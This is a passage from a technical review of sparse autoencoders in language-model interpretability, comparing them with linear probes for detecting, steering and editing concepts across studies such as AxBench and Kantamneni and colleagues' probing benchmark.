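Massive activations explain much of the disagreement between runs over the latents that seem to matter most to a model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five of their ten models, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents, on average, had no match in another run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no match.

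Let p be the direction of the massive activations and q any direction orthogonal to it. The latents (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, active at equal strength, add up to a multiple of p because their q components cancel. This works for any q, so each run can use different latents to rebuild p. Removing one latent leaves the other's q component uncancelled, which disrupts the model and makes the removed latent look important.

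A TopK SAE has no penalty on the size of its latent values, so its loss doesn't favour a single latent along p over such a pair. A penalty would be larger for the pair, because its values add up to √2 times the value of the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The same kind of penalty also encourages splitting, so making latents more reproducible doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the network's features.

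Delisle and Tan's preferred solution is to subtract the component along p before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the match rate among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the match rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement about ordinary latents must have other causes.

### How many known features do SAEs recover?

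Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations in 100 dimensions. They used 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active on each input. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs but fixes the average, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When the features had very different frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of them, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, though all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

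Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. By our calculation, the most common 8% of features in this test account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. Many of the missing features would count fully towards a network's capacity, even though they contribute little to its average activation.

The test's features are independent, which makes them easier to recover than a language model's, but they are also packed far more densely. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in a readout has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 420 false alarms per input. For 160 active features at the width of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation would be 0.26 (our arithmetic). The recovery rates of 7% to 9% shouldn't be taken as estimates for language models.

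In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. At most a quarter of the features can therefore have a latent of their own.

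A latent's F1 score combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of its matched feature's occurrences that it detects. Latents in the best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, while supervised probes reached 0.97. If both shares were 88%, a latent would miss about one occurrence in eight, and about one in eight of its activations would be wrong. The score doesn't measure how many of the 16,384 features the latents recover.

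Since every feature in this test is a linear direction by design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the errors come from the SAEs and not from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis. They also tested the more flexible step-by-step encoder of Costa and colleagues. It explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. As they reduced the number of dimensions, its explained variance increased while its match with the features got worse. Such an encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to rebuild activations without learning the features.

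The best design depends on the set-up. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With 100 active latents, the averages rose to 0.83 and 0.38. But in a small test with 128 features that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, raising the number of active latents from 20 to 50 reduced TopK's recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%. Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for a language model.

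Researchers can find more of the rare concepts by changing the training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that sample more text from a specialised field or give extra weight to examples that an SAE reconstructs badly. But these methods also make the number of features an SAE finds depend even more on which texts and concepts the researchers care about.

### Can a nearly random dictionary score as well?

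For real language models, researchers judge latents indirectly, for example by whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs need learned directions to score well on such measures. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder vectors. The second had decoder vectors that started at random values and could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third had fixed random encoder vectors, so training could adjust only its thresholds and decoder.

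The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five latents for a concept; guessing would give 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing |
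|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The descriptions of latents were also about as accurate for the nearly random decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current evaluations can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

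However, no single restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The paper's summary compares restricted scores of 0.69 for detection and 0.73 for editing with the trained SAE's 0.72 on both, but the 0.69 comes from the fixed decoder and the 0.73 from the nearly random one. In statistical tests across layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

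The nearly random decoder can also learn a substantial part of the true features. A vector at the limit can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random start and u is any direction orthogonal to r. If u is the direction of a true feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions at this width (our arithmetic). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which shows that the latents can't match the features closely.

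A stricter limit is therefore more informative. If a latent's decoder vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting vector, its cosine with a feature orthogonal to that starting vector can only reach about 0.3. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the detection score to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68. So most of the editing score doesn't depend on decoder vectors closely matching the network's features.

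The encoders explain some of the detection results. Both versions with a restricted decoder had a freely trained encoder, so a latent could learn to detect a concept even though its decoder vector couldn't represent it. The fixed random encoder is the harder test, and it still reached 0.64 with one latent. With 73,728 random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

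Noise in the evaluations makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For detection with one latent, two scores from single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A version of the test with 113 data sets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004. Repeating the comparison with the larger test would show more precisely how much training the directions contributes.

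Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that SAE latents can still help researchers explore a model when they don't know in advance which concepts to look for. A few meaningful latents among thousands are enough for this kind of exploration, but counting a network's features would require nearly every latent to match a different feature and nearly every feature to have a latent.

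## Which detects a known concept better, a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature?

A researcher who has texts labelled for a known concept can train a probe on the raw activations to detect it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher can instead use the value of one latent, train a small classifier on a few latents, or train a classifier on all of them. Labels help even with a single latent, because the researcher can use them to find which of the thousands of latents best fits the concept. Without labels, the researcher has to pick a latent by its written description.

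An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. They often contain less, because only a few latents are active at a time and part of the activation remains unexplained. Suppose 100 features with orthogonal representation vectors are active at equal strength. Each supplies 1% of the activation's squared length, so an SAE that explains 80% of that squared length could miss any 20 of them (our arithmetic). A probe on the raw activation could still detect those 20.

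Latents also have an advantage over a linear probe because the encoder is nonlinear. For example, when two rare features share one dimension, a ReLU can separate them far better than a linear readout. A classifier on latents could therefore beat a linear probe, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Which readouts survive compression?

SAE training penalises squared error, which is a poor measure of what a probe needs. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compares the two in a simplified case, where a reconstruction can keep only a fixed number of directions. Leaving out a direction along which the activations have variance v adds v to the squared error. For linear readouts with a penalty λ on large weights, averaged over all possible targets, the cost of leaving it out is

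(v / (v + λ))²

With λ = 1, leaving out a direction with variance 100 adds 25 times as much squared error as leaving out one with variance 4. The corresponding losses for readouts are 0.98 and 0.64, a ratio of only 1.5 (our arithmetic). Training on squared error therefore gives little weight to low-variance directions that a probe could read well.

Deshpande then added the readout error to the training loss of SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents of which about 32 are active per token. The paper compares the predictions of linear readouts fitted to the reconstructions with those of readouts fitted to the original activations. In three pairs of training runs, the new loss reduced the squared difference between these predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error. Readouts were clearly better with the new SAEs for 67% to 69% of the random targets and clearly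 worse for 9% to 10%. Two SAEs can therefore have the same reconstruction error and almost the same number of active latents but preserve different concepts.

An SAE that keeps a concept readable does not necessarily concentrate it in a few latents. Deshpande compared a new SAE with an ordinary one, both trained on Pythia-160M, by fitting probes to five selected latents at a time across 60 families of concepts. The new SAE's average AUROC was 0.004 lower than the ordinary SAE's, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. This is only one pair of SAEs, but the result gives no sign that preserving readouts better leads to cleaner latents.

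### Probes on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs help detect known concepts. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. In the main tests, the probes read the activation at the last token of each text, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

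Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training texts. The baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

If researchers try many detectors and report the one with the best test score, the method with the most variants has an unfair advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a user who picks the detector with the best AUROC on validation texts and then applies it to new ones. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC is the gain from having an SAE.

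With up to 1,024 training examples in balanced classes, the user would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This didn't surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, because with plenty of good data a probe hardly needs help. They expected SAEs to be more useful with poor data, where a dictionary of meaningful concepts might steer the probe away from accidental patterns. They tested four such conditions:

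| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language, with altered names or with harder examples (8 tasks) | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

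With label noise or shifted data, validation scores are a poor guide to test scores, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activation. It repeated all the tests on Llama 3.1 8B except the one on shifted data, and again found no average benefit from SAE probes, although they did better on a few tasks.

The result for very small training sets mostly shows what happens when a user always prefers an SAE. With only a few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. But this rule doesn't explain the overall result, because the best SAE probe also did worse than the baselines on average in a direct comparison.

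Increasing the SAE dictionary from 16,000 to 1 million latents didn't improve the probes, but having more active latents per token did. This suggests that the probes were limited by information missing from the sparse code rather than by how finely it divided concepts. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

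In one of the shifted tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. On French translations it reached only 0.64, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. However, Templeton and colleagues found many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages, and even in images.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to repair three of the shifted probes. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. The AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than it had fallen because of the shift, and dropping latents didn't help on the third. In the living-room task, the latent that worked best on the French texts had a description about scientific experiments, and the language model had ranked it last.

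Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on the raw activation remained accurate on kinds of requests that were missing from the training data. Probes on a small set of SAE latents could fit the training data but did worse on the new kinds. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new kinds, which suggests that the SAE had dropped information the probes needed.

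### Reading more than the last token

Some studies have found an advantage for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage in 2024 on artificial texts about biological weapons, and Gallifant and colleagues reported one in 2025 on safety-related data sets. Both studies used the latents from every token of a text, whereas the probes in the main tests of Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. The last token may carry little information about a concept that appears early in the text.

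Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on a random sample of their data sets. SAE probes on the last token beat the baseline in 2.2% of cases. When the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they won in 19.6% of cases, but the baseline still saw only the last token. The researchers then gave the baseline access to all tokens too, with a probe that learns how much weight to give each one:

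score = Σ_t α_t (v·x_t), where α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The vector v detects the concept, and q determines which tokens count most. With this baseline, the SAE probes won in 8.7% of cases. According to the paper, the sample had 60 data sets, but by our arithmetic the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and none matches a whole number of wins out of 60. Either way, the change from 19.6% to 8.7% comes from a few data sets.

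Bricken and colleagues had also given their baseline all the tokens, but by taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activation. Taking the highest value works for latents because each latent is supposed to stand for one concept, but the highest value of a residual stream coordinate mixes contributions from many features. This kind of baseline did poorly in the tests of Kantamneni and colleagues.

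Gallifant and colleagues differed in more ways. They trained classifiers on the whole dictionary, converted each latent to a yes-or-no value, and compared the classifiers with probes that read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion with the same threshold, and it made their SAE probes worse. Both studies combined information across tokens, so that step alone can't explain why their results differ. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters but may not account for the whole disagreement. To find the cause, researchers would have to match the model, data, latent selection method and classifier across studies. Until then, the positive result shows only that a classifier on many latents can beat a last-token probe, and such a classifier could still lose to a probe that reads the whole text.

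### Concepts taken from the dictionary itself

AxBench's detection test seems to favour SAEs, because Wu and colleagues took every concept from the description of an SAE latent that was supposed to detect it. The test covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The supervised methods learned from labelled texts, and then all methods scored about 72 new texts per concept. Some of the new texts were hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For example, a detector for river banks should ignore a text about savings banks.

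| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Main direction of variation among positive texts | 0.652 |

The top three methods don't differ significantly. Using the training labels to choose the latent closes 90% of the gap between the latent chosen by its description and difference in means (our arithmetic). Most of the SAE's shortfall therefore comes from descriptions that don't fit their latents, a problem Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in another Gemma SAE that detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

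A classifier that uses only word counts, and not the language model, does about as well as the best latent, so the remaining gap is limited evidence about how well each method detects concepts. The texts must contain many surface clues, probably because the language model that wrote the positive examples used a few telltale words. High scores on this test therefore don't show that a method detects a concept in subtler forms. The paper is also inconsistent about how it combines token scores into a text score, giving the maximum in one place and the average in another. Averaging would disadvantage latents that respond to only one or two tokens in a long text.

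Small differences in AUROC can matter for rare concepts. Suppose 1% of texts contain a concept, scores for texts with and without it are normally distributed with the same spread, and we set the threshold to catch half of the texts that contain it. We calculate that 28% of the flagged texts would contain the concept with an AUROC of 0.942, 17% with 0.917, and 2% with 0.695. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that about 1% were positive, the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

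### Few examples and unknown concepts

All these tests use labeled examples of the concept, and most use dozens or hundreds. Templeton and colleagues compared latents and probes using only a few. For several concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, they had found a latent with a handful of positive and negative prompts. They made a probe from the same prompts by subtracting the activations of the negative prompts from those of the positive ones. They couldn't tell what the probes detected from the texts that scored highest on them, although the latents were easy to interpret. They noted that the comparison covers only probes made from very few examples, so it doesn't show that probes are useless in general.

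A simple model shows why probes made from few examples do badly. Suppose each text has 100 other active features of equal strength, drawn from a very large number of features with random directions at a width of 4,096. Subtracting the activations of a text without the concept from those of a text with it gives the concept's vector plus about 200 others. We calculate that a probe made from one such pair has an AUROC of about 0.6, rising to 0.84 with ten pairs and 0.99 with 72 pairs, the number used in AxBench. Real texts share common features such as genre and style, which makes the problem harder than in this model.

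A good latent already points in the right direction, so the examples only have to identify it. But one pair of texts isn't enough, because about 100 latents would be active on the positive text and not on the negative one. Descriptions of the latents can narrow the choice, as can a person who looks at the texts that activate each one. Kantamneni and colleagues selected latents from the labels alone, which may partly explain why SAEs didn't help them with scarce data. Their result shows that SAEs don't improve an automatic procedure with few examples, but they didn't test whether SAEs help a researcher who can read descriptions and discard implausible latents.

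Templeton and colleagues also argued that an SAE needs to be trained only once to produce millions of directions, whereas each probe needs its own labelled data. This argument is weaker now that language models can write the examples, which has lowered the price of labels. At the $0.008 per concept that Wu and colleagues paid, examples for a million concepts would cost $8,000 (our arithmetic). SAEs have similar costs, because researchers have to describe the latents, which they also use language models to do.

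Labels only cover concepts someone has already thought of. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are the wrong tool for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. On this view, the negative results on detection don't count against using SAEs for exploration.

While examining a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. For example, it flagged "He will can go", which the data set lists as grammatical. They had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression on the raw activation did. A classifier with only one input has less opportunity to learn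 the errors in its training labels. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

The other discovery was that a data set for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's partly tested how texts end. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

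In both cases, the researchers later found that they could have noticed the problem without an SAE. The logistic regression probe flagged similar mislabelled sentences, and the other probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. But they had already learned from the latents what to look for, so these results don't show that SAEs add nothing to exploration. Testing that would require one group of researchers to search with SAEs and another without them, with neither knowing what there was to find.

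### New combinations of concepts

The comparisons so far don't show whether a linear probe is a good standard. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs can fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination.

For example, suppose the vectors for "cat", "happy" and "French" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), so three features share two dimensions. The training texts are either happy and about cats, with the activation (1, 1), or happy and French, with the activation (−0.6, 0.2). For an activation (x, y), the linear probe with the widest gap between the two groups predicts "cat" when 1.6x + 0.8y is above 0.8. This probe classifies every training text correctly, but a text that is French and about cats but not happy has the activation (0.4, −0.8). It scores 0, which is below the threshold, so the probe fails to detect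 "cat".

Training on all the combinations would solve the problem in this example, but not when features vary in strength. Suppose the probe should detect "cat" only when its value is above 0.5. It should accept two texts with a cat value of 0.6, one also fully French, at (0, −0.8), and the other also fully happy, at (0.6, 1). It should reject a text with only a cat value of 0.4, at (0.4, 0), one that is only happy, at (0, 1), and one with no features, at (0, 0). The point halfway between the two positive texts, (0.3, 0.1), is also a weighted average of the three negative ones, with weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15. A linear probe that rejects all three negative texts must reject this point, so it must also reject at least one of the positive texts.

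Sparse coding instead searches for a small set of feature values that rebuilds each activation, as basis pursuit does. If values can't be negative and at most two features are active, the only solution for (0.4, −0.8) is 1 for cat and 1 for French. The calculation requires the correct vectors, but it doesn't depend on which combinations of features appeared in the training texts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that this matters for language models by comparing the widths that the two kinds of readout need for a million concepts with 100 active at once. They give about 920 dimensions for sparse coding and 20,000 for linear readouts. A typical model's width, 4,096, falls between the two. But they calculated these numbers from growth rates by setting the unknown constants to 1. The rate for linear readouts is also for the worst case, so the comparison doesn't show how often a probe on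 a real model would fail.

The main experiments used artificial activations generated from known features, usually with 10 active at a time. The task was to tell whether the first feature's value was above 0.5. During training, this feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and during testing only with features from the second half. The experiments compared a linear probe, several SAEs and FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse coding problem for each activation through repeated small corrections. The same kind of classifier was trained on the output of every method to make the comparison fair.

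Given the true feature vectors, FISTA let the classifier reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations contained the necessary information. When FISTA also had to learn the vectors, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more features, it fell behind the probe. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

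To find out what was wrong with the SAEs, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept their decoder vectors and replaced the encoder with FISTA. The correlation between estimated and true feature values hardly improved, remaining between about 0.15 and 0.4, while dictionaries learned with FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, whose vectors point in the wrong directions. Choi and colleagues instead blamed the one-pass encoder for much of the trouble with SAEs. Both can be right, because an encoder that picks the wrong latents during training may also lead the decoder to learn the wrong vectors, which replacing the encoder afterwards would not fix.

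Not all the SAEs in these experiments were good examples of the method. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions kept about 90% of their latents active, so their codes weren't sparse. The TopK version, which limits how many latents can be active, learned vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. Its latent values correlated at about 0.87 with the true values, even on new combinations.

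A shortage of data may explain part of the failure with many features. The tests with different numbers of features used 5,000 training examples each, so each feature was active in about 500 examples when there were 100 features, but in only about 10 when there were 5,000. In a separate test with 100 features, learning the dictionary with FISTA gave a correlation of 0.5 when each feature was active about 10 times and 0.98 when it was active about 100 times (we calculated the activity counts). If 5,000 features also need about 100 activations each, they would require at least 50,000 examples. More data didn't help the SAEs in that test, and the JumpReLU version got worse.

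Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the methods to real activations, using eight text classification tasks. In the corrected version of the paper, the average accuracies are:

| Model | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | Probe on the raw activation | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.8% | 95.6% | 94.6% |

On Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the probe on six. Its average lead over the probe is only 0.17 percentage points in both models, which for Pythia-70M is no larger than the variation between training runs. The Pythia-70M dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so these results may not hold for SAEs with normal amounts of training. With 200 correction steps per activation, sparse coding also takes about 400 times as many multiplications as one pass through an SAE's encoder (our arithmetic).

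None of the eight tasks tests new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, so their evidence of failure on new combinations comes entirely from artificial data. The living-room task comes close to such a test, since the phrase appeared in English during training and in French during the test. When the test data differed from the training data in this way, SAE probes often did worse than linear probes, as in the artificial experiments, but Kantamneni and colleagues didn't include sparse coding in their comparison.

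## Which is better for steering and editing, and do several concepts interfere?

To steer a language model, a researcher adds a multiple of some vector v to the residual stream while the model writes:

x′ = x + s v

Adding s·v to the residual stream shifts the readout of each feature i by s(b_i·v), where b_i is that feature's readout vector. If v is a feature's representation vector and all readouts are exact, that feature's readout rises by s and the others stay the same. A feature's readout vector is the right one for detection, but adding it usually changes other features' readouts too.

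In the two-dimensional example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the readout vectors were (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Adding (1, 0) raises the cat readout by 1 and doesn't change the happy readout. The shortest vector that raises the cat readout by 1 is (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8 and points along the cat readout vector. It also lowers the happy readout by 0.6, so steering toward "cat" with a probe's vector would make the text less happy.

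In a trained network, the effect depends on how the later layers read the stream, so researchers have to compare steering vectors by experiment.

### Steering scores in AxBench

Wu and colleagues used AxBench's concepts to test steering as well as detection. For each concept, they steered the model towards it while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, used five of the instructions to pick the best one and reported the score on the other five.

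| Method | Average of four layers | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
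| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction went before the user's request. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small transformation of its activations. The other methods add a single vector. Finetuning all the weights scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on 20 concepts in the smaller model.

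The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the distinction between readout and representation vectors. Each SAE latent has a separate vector for each role, and Wu and colleagues used the encoder's for detection and the decoder's for steering. Using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection but not steering, so a latent that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model toward it.

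ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means. It learns a vector that makes responses with the concept more likely, so its training takes the later layers into account. That can't fully explain its score, because another method trained an added vector on the same responses, but not for detection, and scored only 0.026. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks together may explain ReFT-r1's advantage. However, the other method's vector was also the only one whose length they didn't fix at 1, so the lack of detection training may not be the only reason it scored lower.

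With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Prompting doesn't have this problem, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was larger in the larger model. Prompting averaged 0.71 and ReFT-r1 0.57 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.07 and 0.52 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Can a better choice of latents close the gap?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many latents mainly detect patterns in the input and are the wrong ones to steer with. To choose better ones, they multiply a latent's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes. This output score needs no labels and only one pass through the model.

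In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high output scores occurred mostly in the last third of the layers. Latents in the first half often responded to the same tokens their decoder vectors promoted, but had almost no effect on the output. For example, a layer 8 latent detects the word "primary", but weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Steering with a layer 22 latent that had a high output score produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

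Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. The table compares their results with the scores from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
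| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Selecting latents by output score accounts for 71% of the total improvement at layer 20, but only 25% at layer 31 (our arithmetic). The rest appeared before any selection, so other changes to the procedure must have caused it. One possible cause is the steering strength, which Arad and colleagues set as a multiple of the largest latent value on the prompt. Supervised vectors might benefit from the same changes, but the comparison uses the original AxBench scores for those vectors.

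Selection also removes concepts from the test. In a sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of latents. The filtered scores therefore cover only concepts whose latents steer well, while the score for ReFT-r1 covers all 500 concepts. To steer towards an excluded concept, a researcher would need another latent or another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions of the latents with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For 11 forums, they tested how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. To steer Gemma 2 9B, they set the latent to a fixed value chosen separately for each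 pair.

With tags from several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, which scored about 0.6 in AxBench on this model. That is three to four times AxBench's score for latents, but below the score for prompting. The result held at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used while developing the method, as well as at layer 32.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the choice of latents and labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The latents they selected steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions. Leaving out the output score and using less sparse SAEs each made only a modest difference.

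Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate strength for each concept as a change from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report doing this too, so it can't explain the gap.

Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts to write about. But easier concepts can't explain all of the latents' improvement, because the new labels nearly closed the gap between latents and prompting in the rating for including the concept. Latents still score lower overall, mainly because the steered model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a latent for alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. With a latent for China, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing.

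Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Their results show that some latents steer well when they have accurate labels. But they tested only the best matches, so the results don't show how often an SAE has a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another set of SAEs.

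### Editing names in a known task

You can't tell from a steering score whether a vector changes only the intended concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using the supervised dictionary for GPT-2 small mentioned earlier and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The dictionary covers three attributes: the name that appears once (the correct next word), the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first.

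The vector for each value is the average activation with that value minus the overall average. Makelov and colleagues rebuild an activation as

overall average + u_single + u_repeated + u_order

To change the single name from Mary to Alice, they subtract Mary's vector from the activation and add Alice's. They count an edit as accurate if the model then predicts the same next token as it does when they insert the activation from a sentence containing the new name. Unlike steering, this edit removes the old value as well as adding the new one. The activations are inputs and outputs of attention heads, not the whole residual stream.

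They compared these dictionaries with SAEs on three tests:

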